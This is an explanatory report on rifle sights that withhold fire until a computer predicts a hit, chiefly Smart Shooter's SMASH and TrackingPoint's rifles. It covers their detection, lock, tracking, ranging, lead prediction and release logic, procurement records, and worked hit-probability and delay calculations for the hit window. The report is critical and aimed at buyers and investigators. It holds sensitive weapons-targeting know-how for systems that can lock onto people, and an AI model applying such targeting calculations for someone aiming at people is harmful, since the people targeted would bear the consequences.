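# Rifle sights that withhold fire until a computer predicts a hit: how they work, how they fail and how to judge them

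## What a sight that withholds fire does, and who uses one

A few rifle sights can stop the rifle from firing. Each has a camera, a computer and a connection to the trigger. The soldier selects a target in the image and holds the trigger down, and the rifle fires only when the computer predicts that the round will hit. Armies buy these sights mainly to shoot down small drones, which are hard to hit with an ordinary sight, but the sights also work against people on the ground. The ones now selling in large numbers are the SMASH sights made by Smart Shooter, an Israeli company.

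### One shot, as the soldier experiences it

To shoot at a small drone, a soldier points the rifle at it and presses a button on the front of the rifle, and a box appears around the drone in the sight. The soldier then presses the trigger and keeps it pressed. A mark in the display shows where the rifle has to point, and the rifle fires only when the soldier moves the crosshair onto the mark. Centrum.cz's *Izraelská AI převzala kontrolu nad spouští vojenské zbraně* (2026), a Czech news article, describes this sequence for SMASH. In Schogol's *Army orders rifle-mounted smart scopes to down small drones* (2026), Scott Thompson, who runs Smart Shooter's American operations, says more briefly that the user identifies the target and locks on it, and the sight then follows its movements and "synchronizes the shot".

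The aiming mark rarely sits on the drone, because while the bullet is in flight it drops, the wind pushes it sideways and the drone moves on. *Advanced Fire Control Technology for Small Arms* (Rice, 2010), a US Army briefing, defines fire control as the science of offsetting the direction of fire from the line of sight to hit the target. A *fire-control sight* tracks a target and computes where the rifle must point to hit it. Only some fire-control sights also have an *interlock*, a device that prevents the shot until a set condition is met.

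The *lock* is the shooter's selection of one object in the image, and the *tracker* is the software that finds this object again in each new video frame. The *hit window* is the area around the computed aim point within which the interlock lets the rifle fire. The *release* is the moment when the interlock lets the rifle fire while the shooter holds the trigger. *Hit probability* is the chance that a single shot strikes the target the shooter is aiming at.

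The soldier decides whether to shoot, and the computer sets the moment of firing. The soldier chooses the object, presses the trigger and can let go of it before the shot is released. In the Czech article's headline, an Israeli AI takes control of the trigger, while Globes' *Smart Shooter wins $150m US drone interception deal* (2026) reports the company's position that the decision to fire remains with the operator. Both are partly right. An investigator who asks only who pulled the trigger will miss the computer's role in the timing.

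### Predicting a hit and approving a target

The interlock depends on a prediction of whether the round will strike the locked object. The computer makes that prediction from range, wind, the target's movement and the direction of the barrel, none of which bears on whether the soldier may shoot the object. The prediction would be the same for an enemy fighter, a fighter who is surrendering or a farmer with a spade over his shoulder, so the interlock will let the rifle fire at any of them once it points the right way.

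Advertising and official announcements can obscure this by using the word "recognise". The British Army's *Game-changing anti-drone weapon sight for Army's close combat soldiers*, for example, describes a sight that can recognise a target, track its movements and keep its lock even if the target or the user moves. This kind of recognition picks out an object in the picture but does not establish whose drone it is, and a friendly unit's quadcopter may look exactly like a hostile one.

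Anyone who approves such a sight or investigates a death needs separate names for the different things that can go wrong. A *misidentification* occurs when the shooter locks the sight onto a person or object that should not be shot, and the interlock may still work as designed. A *false release* is a shot that the interlock allows although it will miss the locked target, or although the lock has moved to something the shooter did not choose. A *false block* occurs when the interlock withholds a shot that the shooter needed and had the right to take. An *override* is any means of firing without a lock, such as switching the interlock off. *Wrongful death* here means the death of someone who should not have been shot or of someone whom a false block left undefended; in civil law the term means a claim by the family of a person killed through another's fault.

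A good interlock protects bystanders by reducing the number of rounds that miss the target and hit whatever is behind it. It does not protect a person the soldier has locked onto by mistake, and may put that person in more danger, since a hurried shot through an ordinary sight might have missed. A record of accurate shooting is evidence that the prediction works, but it provides very little evidence about whether soldiers choose the right targets.

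### Aim points, interlocks and moving mounts

Journalists use "smart scope" for devices that divide the work between soldier and machine in quite different ways. The simplest display a corrected aim point and leave everything else to the shooter. Popular Science's *Self-Correcting Laser Rifle Sight Gives the Most Accurate Shot Yet* describes one from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. A sensor measures slight disturbances in the barrel, and the sight shifts the crosshair to allow for them. If the sensor is wrong, the shot goes astray, but a display-only sight cannot wrongly block a shot, because the rifle fires whenever the shooter pulls the trigger.

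With an interlock sight such as SMASH, the soldier aims the rifle by hand and the sight controls the timing of the shot. The following sections cover this arrangement.

Motorised mounts also point the barrel. Smart Shooter sells one, the SMASH Hopper, a remote-controlled weapon station for tripods, masts and light vehicles. DroneXL (2026), a trade blog, reports that the Hopper already works with a radar on US Marine platforms, and that the process runs from radar track to firing solution "without a human in the aiming loop". That phrase covers only aiming, so a buyer should ask separately who selects the target and who gives the order to fire.

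The differences between the products matter in procurement because one contract can cover several of them. Smart Shooter's newest order, from an unnamed European member of NATO, is for rifle sights, but UA.News' *Smart Shooter receives $1.1m NATO contract* reports that it includes options for the Hopper, a mount that a soldier operates remotely. An approval that depends on a soldier holding and steering the rifle would not fit the Hopper.

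### From a sniper project to a product

In the 1990s, the US Army built rifles that withheld fire until a computer predicted a hit. US Special Operations Command sponsored the work, called Project White Feather, to get a much better chance of killing a man-sized target at 1,200 metres. *White Feather* (Von Wahlde, 2008) is the Army Research Laboratory's summary of the project. Sensors on the rifle measured how the barrel moved up, down and sideways. The shooter placed a crosshair, the "inertial reticle", over the target, and the computer shifted it to counter the rifle's motion so that it appeared fixed in space. A second mark showed the aim point, corrected for range and crosswind. The shooter enabled the firing circuit and steered the rifle to bring the two marks together. The computer predicted when they would meet and began the firing sequence early enough for the bullet to leave the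 muzzle at that moment.

One early prototype was an M16 rifle with a camera for a sight and a portable television for a display. The shooter positioned the reticle with a thumb joystick, held down a switch instead of the trigger and swung the rifle. Von Wahlde reports that it was very accurate when fired from the hip.

In September 1995 the laboratory compared one of its engineers, who had little shooting experience, with a trained Army sniper. Each fired ten rounds at a target 800 metres away in a headwind that kept shifting from side to side. The sniper lay prone with a standard rifle and judged the wind by eye. The engineer sat and used a rifle fitted with the inertial reticle, while six wind gauges along the range fed corrections to the computer. The sniper's group was tight but centred 0.46 mils (about 37 centimetres) to the right of the target's centre, and one round hit. The engineer's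 group was centred 0.1 mils (about 8 centimetres) off, and nine of his ten rounds fell within the target's width.

The sideways spread of the two groups was nearly the same (0.18 mils for the sniper, 0.21 for the engineer), so the sniper held his rifle at least as steadily. His disadvantage was that he lacked the wind data. Von Wahlde's case for automatic timing is more indirect. He argues that the corrected aim point moved from one side of the target to the other in that wind, so a person would have struggled to pull the trigger at the right instant. That is plausible, and shooters in other field trials in the project also found it difficult to bring the two marks together by hand when one of them kept moving. But the experiment included no shooter who had the wind data and an ordinary trigger, so it cannot show how much withholding the shot contributed. Ten rounds a side is also very few.

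The snipers who tried the system had a different objection. Many seemed reluctant to give up the timing of the shot, even though they still pulled the trigger. The users directed the project to focus only on measuring crosswind, and the automatic release was not issued as a weapon.

The idea returned as a commercial product in January 2013, when TrackingPoint, a Texas company, introduced what it called a precision-guided firearm, a rifle with a video scope and laser rangefinder. Its software followed the target by image processing, whereas White Feather had used sensors to measure the rifle's movement. *Army researchers inspire commercial rifle fire control systems*, an Army press article (Conant, 2014), prints an exchange between von Wahlde and the company. Von Wahlde said that a solenoid, an electrically driven plunger, had pulled the trigger in the Army's prototype, and that this was among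 the features users liked least. TrackingPoint instead adjusted the force that the trigger required, which he called "brilliant". The article's headline presents the Army's work as the inspiration. The company praised White Feather as a study of sniper performance and said that everyone on the team had to read it, but did not confirm that the firing mechanism came from there. The US Army bought six of the systems to test in 2014, and Talon Precision Optics, another American firm, bought TrackingPoint in 2018.

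Michal Mor and Avshalom Ehrlich, both formerly of the Israeli arms maker Rafael, founded Smart Shooter in 2011. According to Ynet's *עסקת ענק לחברה ביטחונית מישראל*, Mor had trained in cognitive psychology and worked on human factors in Rafael's precision-missile division. The idea came from conversations with her husband, whom the army had called up as a reservist for a war in Lebanon. Reservists needed time to regain operational fitness, and a better sight might make up for some of the shooting skill they had lost. The company's rapid growth came later, because of drones.

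### Who buys SMASH

The United States is now a large customer. Globes reports, citing the company, that thousands of SMASH systems are in use across the American military. Much of the recent buying goes through Joint Interagency Task Force 401, a Pentagon body that has coordinated defence against small drones since August 2025.

The price of a single sight is uncertain. The task force's order of March 2026 was worth $6.1 million and, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Joint Interagency Task Force Awards Critical Counter-UAS Contract*, covered 210 SMASH 2000LE sights together with a counter-drone system from another maker, AeroVironment. The total therefore gives no unit price, though several reports treat it as the price of the sights alone. Arutz Sheva's *פתרונות נגד רחפנים* reported that month that Smart Shooter put a contract with the same task force at about $2.4 million, plus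 options worth another $2.3 million. If this is the same order, each sight cost around $11,400, including related services. Arutz Sheva calls the sight the SMASH 3000SA, which is another name for the 2000LE, according to sUAS News' *Smart Shooter Receives Follow-on U.S. Marine Corps Contract for SMASH 2000LE* (2026). The US Navy has also placed an order, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's Smart Shooter wins $5.8 million contract with US Marine Corps*.

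| Date | Buyer | Sum | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | US Army | $13 million | DroneXL |
| March 2026 | Task Force 401 | $6.1 million, including another maker's system | U.S. Department of War |
| May 2026 | US Army | $10.7 million, number of sights undisclosed | Schogol |
| June 2026 | US Navy | $1.8 million | The Jerusalem Post |
| June 2026 | US Marine Corps | $3.4 million, about $5.8 million with options | sUAS News |
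| September 2026 | Task Force 401 | up to $150 million over 36 months | Globes |
| November 2026 | Unnamed European NATO member | $1.1 million | UA.News |

The $150 million is a ceiling. The agreement, which Smart Shooter announced on 30 September 2026, makes the company the task force's sole supplier of SMASH systems and sets the terms for future orders, but it does not commit the government to buying any particular quantity, so the company will not count the sum in its order backlog, according to Globes. The European contract of 30 November is the newest, and delivery is due in the second quarter of 2027.

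Some units on operations have received these sights. DroneXL reports that the 11th Marine Expeditionary Unit trained with the SMASH 2000L aboard the USS Portland in April 2026, during the American and Israeli campaign against Iran.

Israeli forces use the sight under the name Dagger, and Globes reports that they have used it against attack drones in the war that began in October 2023. Britain's defence procurement agency, DE&S, first ordered 225 sights for £4.6 million under a five-year framework worth up to £20 million. These were for very-high-readiness units, initially for use on the SA80 A3 rifle. By June 2025 British soldiers were demonstrating a magnifying version at an exercise in Germany (Army Recognition, *British Army Demonstrates SMASH X4 Sight Mounted on SA80A3 Rifle*, 2025). Australia has a 2025 contract, worth less than $500,000, to evaluate the technology.

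### Bought for drones, able to lock people

The American orders of 2026 are for defence against drones, and the sight has a drone mode that adapts the tracker to small, fast objects. Smart Shooter also sells the sight for use against ground targets, which can be vehicles or people. In its announcement of the May order, which Schogol summarises, the company says that the sight lets shooters track and hit both ground and aerial targets. The Fairfax County Economic Development Authority's *Smart Shooter Expands U.S. Operations with New Offices in Herndon, Virginia* (2026), published in October, uses similar wording.

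The Turkish news article *Smart Shooter, NATO üyesi Avrupa ülkesine 1,1 milyon dolarlık İHA sözleşmesi imzaladı* refers to international reports that the Israeli army tested Smart Shooter's rifle-mounted and remote-controlled systems on Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza. This evidence is second-hand, and the article does not identify the reports or describe any single shot.

The purpose named in the contract is therefore a poor guide to what soldiers will be able to do with the sight. If they are meant to shoot only at drones, the rules of use have to include that restriction, or the buyer has to specify a version that cannot lock onto anything else. If they may also lock onto people, success against drones is not enough evidence to approve the sight. A drone in open sky usually has nothing near it that the tracker could mistake for it, whereas a person in a street may be standing next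 to several others of the same size and shape.

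## From lock to shot: what the system checks at each step

Before an interlock sight releases a shot, its computer has to find objects in the picture and follow the one the soldier locks. It then estimates the object's distance, predicts where it will be when the bullet arrives, and compares that position with where the barrel points. The fullest public account of these steps is Smart Shooter's US patent 10,097,764, which Avshalom Ehrlich, one of the company's founders, applied for in 2012. The patent, *Firearm, aiming system therefor, method of operating the firearm* (Ehrlich, 2018), describes a camera, an image processor, a display and a firing processor that permits the shot only if it calculates that the round will hit.

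A patent is limited evidence of what a sight on sale does. Its numbered claims define what the owner can stop others from making or selling, and its description lists variants, some of which may never be built. Brochures, manuals and soldiers' accounts are better evidence, though they give far less detail.

### Finding candidates

The computer first separates objects from their surroundings. Ehrlich names three signs it can use, alone or together: an outline that stands out from the background, movement, and heat above a set level in an infrared image. The display then highlights those objects. The method assumes that objects that stand out in these ways deserve the soldier's attention, and Ehrlich treats movement in particular as a good sign of a potential target. That may be right on an empty hillside, but in a village the same rule highlights anyone who is walking.

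The British version of SMASH also relies on movement. Forces News' *New intelligent sighting system lets British forces SMASH aerial drones* reports that a quadcopter's turning rotors or a fixed-wing drone's rocking trigger the box that appears around the target. Detection can also start outside the sight. Calibre Defence's *DSEI UK 2025 SMASH 3000 for heavy machine guns unveiled* (2025) summarises a press release about a battle management system that passed targeting data to ATAK, a map application for soldiers, and from there to the sight. A soldier using such a link may be looking at an object because a distant sensor or another person picked it out, so an investigator would also need the records from that source.

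### The lock

At this step a person decides what to shoot. Wasserbly (2023), reporting for Janes on the SMASH 2000L, describes a switch on the rifle's forestock that the shooter uses to select and lock a target the sight has already boxed. Smart Shooter's *SMASH X4* (2026), a brochure for the magnifying model, gives the order as aim, suggest, lock, lase (measure the range by laser) and fire. Pressing the button brings up the suggestion, and releasing it locks the target. A soldier who has second thoughts while holding the button therefore needs another way to cancel, and the brochure shows none. Training should cover this, and an investigator should find out what the soldier had learned to do.

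In Ehrlich's account, the soldier can lock an object without pointing exactly at it, because the computer draws a larger lockable area around each candidate. The computer highlights the candidate closest to the aim mark. When the soldier locks it, the lock point jumps to the middle of the object, or to the centre of the chest if the computer has recognised a person. The soldier can then shift the point with a small joystick or a four-way button. In some versions, the soldier can also lock an object that the computer has not highlighted.

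This tolerance lets the soldier lock onto a small drone that is hard to keep under the crosshair. It also means the computer helps select the target, because when two people stand close together, a small difference in aim determines which of them the sight offers. The soldier still chooses by accepting or refusing the box on the display, and has to see which person it surrounds.

### Following the object

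The camera sits on the rifle, so everything in the picture moves whenever the soldier's hands do. The tracker has to separate that movement from the target's own. Ehrlich's solution uses fixed objects in the background, such as a house, a rock or a tree. If the tree slides left in the picture, the barrel has swung right by the corresponding angle. The computer subtracts that swing, and any remaining movement is the target's. The computer also needs the barrel's motion later.

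Ehrlich presents measuring motion from the picture as a main advantage of the invention, because the sight can then do without motion sensors on the barrel. Such sensors drift over time, and versions that have them use the background to correct the drift. The task is harder when the soldier is walking or riding in a vehicle, because nearby objects then shift across the picture faster than distant ones. For that case, Ehrlich proposes analyzing the whole pattern of movement, known as optic flow, to pick out an object that does not fit it.

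A drone against a clear sky has no house or tree behind it to serve as a reference point for measuring barrel motion. The patent makes gyroscopes and accelerometers optional, and a sight meant for drones presumably needs them or something equivalent, but Smart Shooter's brochures do not specify how its products measure that motion. A buyer should ask, because the tracker could perform better in a test in front of a treeline than it would against open sky.

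Tracking also assumes that the part of the new frame that best matches the target is still the target. If a man walks behind a wall, one version of Ehrlich's tracker extrapolates his path and picks him up again on the other side. TrackingPoint seems to have taken a more cautious approach with its rifles. According to its owner's manual, *RapidLok Semi-Automatic Rifle*, a "Tracking Lost" message appears when the target leaves the camera's view, goes behind something or turns so far that the software can no longer identify the marked spot.

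### Range

Distance determines how long the bullet flies and how far it drops. A camera cannot measure distance directly, but it can measure the angle that an object fills, and if the computer knows the object's real size, the range follows:

range = real width ÷ angle in radians

For example, a quadcopter 35 centimetres wide that fills 2.33 milliradians of the picture is 150 metres away, because 0.35 divided by 0.00233 is 150 (a milliradian is the angle that one metre fills at a distance of one kilometre). The 35 centimetres depends on an assumption about what kind of object the target is, so Ehrlich suggests combining the method with automatic recognition, which would let the computer compare a person or a tank with the usual size of one. He also lists other clues, including the speed at which the target crosses the display, the focus of the lens and the target's position relative to a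 landmark at a known distance.

A laser rangefinder measures distance by timing the beam's reflection, but the beam may give away the shooter's position. Ehrlich therefore offers alternatives to firing the laser at the moment of lock. The system can use a preset range, estimate the range from the picture, or fire the laser only on the shooter's command or after the first shot, which will already have given away the shooter's position.

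The SMASH X4 has a laser rangefinder that the soldier can activate. Smart Shooter's *SMASH 3000* (2026), the brochure for the lighter, non-magnifying sight, lists no rangefinder and includes no laser step in the firing sequence. It does not explain how the sight determines range. Estimating range from the target's apparent size would fit the patent, but that is an inference.

The advertised range limits against drones also differ, at 250 metres for the X4 and 100 metres for the SMASH 3000. Two years earlier, Smart Shooter's *SMASH 3000* (2024) gave 200 metres for a sight of the same name, and neither brochure explains the change. A unit that based its instructions on the 2024 brochure may be telling soldiers to engage drones at twice the distance the maker now advertises.

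### Where the target will be

The computer now needs data on the bullet's flight and the target's movement. For the bullet, it uses stored tables or equations for the rifle and cartridge, and the soldier has to select the right set. Smart Shooter's *SMASH 2000 PLUS* (2022), for instance, lists two types of 5.56 mm round to choose from for the M4 rifle. The prediction depends on the magazine holding the round the soldier selected. According to its brochure, the X4 also corrects for wind, shooting uphill or downhill, and *cant*, the sideways tilt of the rifle.

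The barrel has to point ahead of a moving target by a distance called the *lead*. Suppose a drone 150 metres away crosses at 15 metres per second, and the bullet averages 800 metres per second over that distance. All three figures are illustrative, and the bullet's speed is an average because a real bullet slows down in flight.

flight time = 150 ÷ 800 ≈ 0.19 seconds

lead = 15 × 0.19 ≈ 2.8 metres

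If the drone is 35 centimetres wide, that lead is eight times its width. A shooter who aims straight at the drone will miss by that much. In the same time the bullet falls about 17 centimetres, so most of the correction here is for the drone's movement.

The computer has to calculate the 15 metres per second, because the camera measures only how fast the drone crosses the view, which is a tenth of a radian (nearly six degrees) per second. A drone twice as far away and twice as fast would cross the view at the same rate, but with the same average bullet speed it would need a lead of about 11 metres. The computer needs the range to tell these cases apart, so an error in the range causes an error in the lead.

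The calculation also assumes that the drone keeps its course while the bullet is in the air, which is fairly safe at 150 metres. If the drone starts braking at 10 metres per second squared (again an illustrative figure) just as the bullet leaves the muzzle, it ends up about 18 centimetres, or half its width, from the predicted point. At 300 metres, with twice the flight time, the difference grows to 70 centimetres and the bullet misses. A better tracker can't prevent this, because the drone changes course after the rifle has fired.

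The 150-metre shot is within Smart Shooter's advertised limit for the X4 but beyond its current advertised limit for the SMASH 3000. TrackingPoint's manual mentions leads of 20 feet (6 metres) or more and recommends shooting at moving targets only when they cross in front of the shooter.

### Comparing and releasing

The computer now compares the direction in which the barrel has to point with its actual direction. In Ehrlich's patent, the rifle can fire when the aim mark enters the hit window, which the patent calls the "epsilon area". The main claim places this window within the target's outline and lets its size and shape change with the target's shape and the likelihood of a hit. The window's size is a compromise between accuracy and delay.

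Timing is difficult because the aim mark never stops moving and the camera records it only at intervals. *Precision Guided Firearm Including an Optical Scope* (Lupher, Kwan and colleagues, 2014), a TrackingPoint patent application, gives 30 or 60 frames per second as examples. At 30 frames per second, a drone flying at 15 metres per second covers half a metre between frames. The application proposes motion sensors to fill these gaps. In each frame, the computer measures the distance between the aim mark and the chosen spot. Once that distance is below a threshold, the computer uses the mark's path to predict when it will be closest to the spot, and times the shot for about that moment. The prediction can also allow for the delay between the trigger's release and the shot.

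The rifle in Ehrlich's patent may fire as soon as the mark enters the window, while the one in Lupher and colleagues' patent application waits for the mark's closest approach within the window. TrackingPoint's manual also describes the closest-approach method, so it supports the application on this point.

To fire, the soldier steers the rifle and keeps the trigger pressed. Lance Corporal Harry Howes, who trained with the British sight, told Forces News that soldiers pull the trigger themselves, but the rifle goes off when the system is "most confident of a hit". A soldier from 16 Air Assault Brigade told Janes that the trigger releases only if an optimum shot is possible. According to Forces News' report on the X4, the trigger unlocks earlier, when the box appears around the target. That is probably a simplification, since Wasserbly's description and the maker's own sequence both require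 alignment as well. But anyone writing rules of use should test this, because a trigger that unlocks when the box appears would not withhold badly aimed shots.

Some SMASH sights may not withhold fire. According to The War Zone's *British Army Paratroopers Get Computerized Rifle Sights To Shoot Down Drones*, Smart Shooter says rifles with its sights can be configured to do so, and the British Army says its X4 rifles do. Smart Shooter called the part that withholds fire a "Fire Block Mechanism" in its 2022 and 2024 brochures and calls it a "Fire Timing Mechanism" in its 2026 brochures. It is unclear whether anything else changed. An approval should identify the mechanism and its settings as well as the sight's model.

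### TrackingPoint's tag and its trigger

A soldier using a SMASH sight locks onto an object with a button and fires with the trigger. TrackingPoint's later rifles used the trigger for both. When the shooter squeezed it partway, the sight measured the range by laser, steadied the picture and showed a red dot. A full squeeze fixed the dot, which TrackingPoint called a tag, to a point on the target and started the tracking. The mechanism then held the trigger until the reticle and the tag lined up again.

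With TrackingPoint's sight, the shooter chose a particular spot on the animal or person, whereas Ehrlich's system locks onto an object and moves the aim to its centre. Using the trigger both to place the tag and to fire is quick, but it leaves less time between choosing and firing. TrackingPoint warned owners not to squeeze the trigger quickly, because they might place the tag by accident. They could reposition it by releasing the trigger and squeezing again. A separate lock button would help an investigation because the soldier performs two distinct acts, which a recording could show separately. Modern Firearms' *Tracking Point* describes an earlier TrackingPoint design that also had a separate button.

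Accounts of that company's trigger disagree about whether the shooter or the computer fires the rifle. The manual says that "the system cannot fire by itself" and that the shooter provides all the force needed for the shot. Modern Firearms, describing the earlier version, says that holding the trigger gives general permission to fire, after which the computer fires the gun automatically. *Trigger assembly and system including a blocking mechanism* (Lupher, Bailey and Reimers, 2017) describes a device that opposes the pull with a greater force until the computer withdraws it. In that design, the computer controls when the shooter's pull fires the rifle, so the manual's statement is accurate about the mechanics but omits the timing. The manual also says the trigger's weight stays "inflated" until the closest approach, which suggests heavy resistance, whereas other passages describe a block,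 a difference that matters to a shooter who wants to force the shot.

TrackingPoint relied on the shooter to judge the wind and enter it in steps of half a mile per hour. In the US Army's 1995 comparison at 800 metres, the trained sniper lacked wind data. If the wind setting is wrong, a rifle will miss consistently to one side even if it fires with perfect timing.

An interlock can also work without locking onto a target. *Apparatus and method for improving hit probability of a firearm* (Shneorson, Sagy and colleagues, 2017), a patent owned by Israel Weapon Industries, describes a rifle whose first round fires normally. Sensors record the direction of the barrel, and while the shooter holds the trigger, the mechanism releases further rounds only when the barrel returns to about that direction. This limits the scatter of a frightened soldier's rapid fire, but it repeats the first aim whether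 or not that aim was good. This design, like Ehrlich's, would meet a specification that requires only that a rifle "withholds fire until aligned".

### Features that exist only on paper

Some options in Ehrlich's patent would let the computer make more of the decision. One version recognises faces and compares them with stored pictures marked as friend or foe. Another receives the positions of friendly forces by radio, displays them and blocks fire on those forces. A third, which is among the numbered claims, locks automatically onto the object nearest the aim mark after each shot. The patent also includes modes for firing without a lock. Lupher, Bailey and Reimers describe a version of TrackingPoint's system that blocks the shot while something stands between the muzzle and the target.

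The current SMASH brochures list none of these functions. The X4 brochure says the sight keeps "friendly forces safe", and the 2022 brochure for the SMASH 2000 PLUS says it avoids collateral damage by hitting only designated targets, but neither they nor the other brochures describe a check on whether the designated target is a friend. An approving officer who has read the patent might assume such a check exists, but should treat it as absent until the maker confirms it in writing and a test shows it working. At least one product has a narrower form of automatic reselection. TrackingPoint's Auto-Acquire mode puts the tag back on the same spot for the next shot, so the shooter chooses once and may fire several times.

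According to Lappin (2022), Smart Shooter says SMASH works "automatically, not autonomously". This fairly describes the documented firing sequence, since the soldier makes the lock and presses the trigger. But on a page about hostage-takers, the company says the computer makes the "split-second decision on the optimum moment to fire". The soldier therefore decides to shoot before the shot is fired, sometimes seconds before, and in that time a man may drop his weapon or a child may step out from behind him. The computer keeps checking the aim, but only the soldier can notice that the reason for shooting has gone and release the trigger.

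| Step | What the sight checks | What it assumes | What it leaves to the soldier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Outline, movement or heat | Objects that stand out may be targets | Deciding what the object is and whose side it is on |
| Lock | Which candidate lies nearest the aim mark | The box surrounds the object the soldier means | Deciding whether to shoot it, and confirming the box |
| Tracking | The object's position in each new frame | The best match is still the same object | Noticing that the lock has moved |
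| Range | Laser reflection or apparent size | The reflection came from the target, or the object has the expected size | Using the laser where there is one, and doubting an implausible range |
| Prediction | Target movement, range and, on some models, tilt and wind | The target holds its course and the ammunition matches the setting | Selecting the ammunition, entering the wind on a TrackingPoint rifle, and judging what lies behind the target |
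| Comparison | Distance between the aim mark and the computed aim point | The sight and the barrel are correctly aligned | Steering the rifle |
| Release | Whether the aim mark is in the hit window while the soldier presses the trigger | The soldier still wants the shot | Letting go if the situation changes |

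## Setting the hit window: accuracy against delay

The size of the hit window affects how long the soldier waits for the shot and how likely it is to hit. With a small window, the rifle fires only when the barrel points almost exactly where it should, so more shots hit. But an unsteady barrel seldom points there, so the soldier has to hold the trigger longer. A large window gives a quicker shot but more misses. Every maker of an interlock sight has to choose a size, or a rule for varying it, and the choice also affects bystanders.

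### The chance of a hit

Engineers usually assume that shooting errors follow the normal distribution, the bell curve in which small errors are common and large ones rare. Strohm (2013), in *An Introduction to the Sources of Delivery Error for Direct-Fire Ballistic Projectiles*, explains the method for the US Army Research Laboratory. In the simplest case the target is round, the shots centre on its middle, and the sideways and vertical errors are independent and equally large. Their standard deviation, σ, measures how widely the shots spread in each direction. The density of shots at a distance d from the centre is then (d/σ²) × exp(−d²/2σ²), and adding this up from the centre to the target's edge, at radius r, gives the hit probability:

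P = 1 − exp(−r²/2σ²)

A target with a radius of σ is hit by 39% of the shots, one with a radius of 2σ by 86%, and one with a radius of 3σ by 99%. These match Strohm's figures. Real drones and people are not round, but a round target is enough to show how the window works. For irregular shapes, Strohm describes a program that simulates thousands of shots with random errors and counts the hits.

Errors from separate causes partly cancel, so their combined standard deviation is less than the sum of the individual ones. It is the square root of the sum of their squares, so the largest error dominates.

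### A worked example

Suppose the target has a radius of 0.15 metres, about the size of a small quadcopter. The soldier's unsteady hold makes the aim wander with a standard deviation of 0.28 metres, measured at the target. Ammunition and other causes add 0.10 metres of scatter that the sight cannot detect. These figures are illustrative.

Without an interlock, the soldier fires at a random moment in this wander:

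combined σ = √(0.28² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.297 metres

P = 1 − exp(−0.15² ÷ (2 × 0.297²)) ≈ 0.12

About 12% of the shots hit. Now the sight lets the rifle fire only when the aim is within 0.10 metres of the computed aim point. The same formula, applied to the wander alone, gives the share of moments when that is true. If the barrel takes up five independent alignments a second, the average wait follows:

share of alignments inside the window = 1 − exp(−0.10² ÷ (2 × 0.28²)) ≈ 0.062

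mean wait = 1 ÷ (5 × 0.062) ≈ 3.2 seconds

When the shot comes, the aim may still be anywhere inside the window. Such offsets are spread almost evenly over a disc, and the standard deviation of an even spread is half the disc's radius, here 0.05 metres. The unseen scatter comes on top:

combined σ = √(0.05² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.112 metres

P = 1 − exp(−0.15² ÷ (2 × 0.112²)) ≈ 0.59

A window of 0.20 metres admits 22.5% of the alignments and cuts the mean wait to 0.9 seconds, but the hit probability falls to 43%. Both hit figures rest on the simplifying assumption that the offset inside the window is normally distributed. A fuller calculation still gives 59% for the smaller window but 41% for the larger one.

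| Window radius | Mean wait | Shots that hit | Misses for each hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interlock | none | 12% | 7.4 |
| 0.20 m | 0.9 s | 43% | 1.3 |
| 0.15 m | 1.5 s | 51% | 0.9 |
| 0.10 m | 3.2 s | 59% | 0.7 |
| 0.05 m | 12.6 s | 65% | 0.5 |

Most of the benefit comes from having a window at all. Halving it from 0.10 to 0.05 metres quadruples the wait but improves accuracy by only six percentage points. The same is true for the safety of a bystander next to the target. In this example, about 24% of bullets pass more than half a metre from the aim point without an interlock, compared with well under 1% with either a 0.10 or 0.20 metre window. A tighter window helps someone directly behind the target more, because near misses that pass the target's edge could still hit them.

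Some waits are much longer than the mean. With the 0.10 metre window, the soldier is still holding the trigger after five seconds in about one case in five. If the target stays in view for two seconds and the soldier gets one shot, the smaller window produces a hit in about 28% of cases, because the rifle often never fires, and the larger one in about 40%. If the target stays for ten seconds, the smaller window does better, with hits in 57% of cases compared with 43%. A designer therefore needs to know how long targets usually remain exposed before choosing the window size.

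The waits depend heavily on the assumption of five independent alignments a second. In *'Active Stabilization' of Firearms by Optical Target Tracking*, a US Army presentation, Rice (2016) puts an unsupported shooter's wobble at 1.5 cycles a second. If that slow movement gave only three independent alignments a second, the waits would grow to 5.4 and 1.5 seconds. But the example assumes the barrel wanders at random, and a soldier who steers toward the aim point will wait less. Ehrlich's patent includes a display arrow that shows which way to move. Firing at the closest approach, as TrackingPoint does, also helps, since an aim mark that has entered a wide window may come much nearer to the centre before it leaves.

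Unsteady aim mainly delays the shot. If the wander doubles to 0.56 metres, the hit probability with the 0.10 metre window barely changes, but the mean wait rises from 3.2 to 12.6 seconds. Range scores based only on the shots fired would therefore be almost as good for a shaky soldier as for a steady one.

### Why no window guarantees a hit

As the window in the example shrinks toward a single point, the hit rate approaches only 68%, while the wait for a shot grows without limit. The remaining misses come from the 0.10 metres of scatter that the sight cannot detect. Strohm lists causes including differences between cartridges, variation in muzzle velocity, wind, air density and errors in the fire-control system itself. A sight can correct for some of these if it measures them, but it cannot predict how the next cartridge will differ from the last. The target can also turn or brake after the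 bullet has left, as drones often do.

Strohm distinguishes random errors, which change with every round, from errors that stay constant through an engagement, such as a wrong range or wind estimate. If an unmeasured wind pushes every bullet 0.15 metres to one side, the best possible result in the example drops from 68% to about 36%. Waiting for a better alignment does not help, because the computer is using the wrong aiming point.

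Zeroing a rifle means adjusting the sight so that bullets land where it points, and a careless zero could matter more with an interlock than without one. Burcham, Harper and Scribner (2018), in *Effects of Sight Type, Zero Methodology, and Target Distance on Shooting Performance*, suggest that for most soldiers the difference between one person's zero and another's may be far smaller than the aiming error. They make an exception for snipers, whose aim is steady enough for the difference to show. A sight that removes most of the aiming error puts an ordinary soldier in roughly the sniper's position. This is an inference, since their experiment used ordinary sights.

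Smart Shooter's *HLS & Law Enforcement* (2025), a page for police buyers, promises to ensure that "innocent civilians are not accidentally getting hit". That is more than this arithmetic allows, because an interlock can make stray bullets much rarer but cannot eliminate them. A miss is also not enough for an investigator to conclude that the sight malfunctioned. In the example, four out of ten shots released through the 0.10 metre window miss even though everything works as designed.

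### Windows that change size

Ehrlich says earlier aiming systems used one fixed tolerance. The window in his patent varies with the target's range, size and movement, the weather and the shooter's steadiness. The software can leave out a person's arms and legs, which move quickly and are hard to hit. He expresses the window's size as a percentage of the area inside the target's outline. At 50% the window covers half the target, and at 150% it extends beyond the outline, so the rifle could fire while aimed slightly to one side of the target. The patent's main claim covers only windows within the outline.

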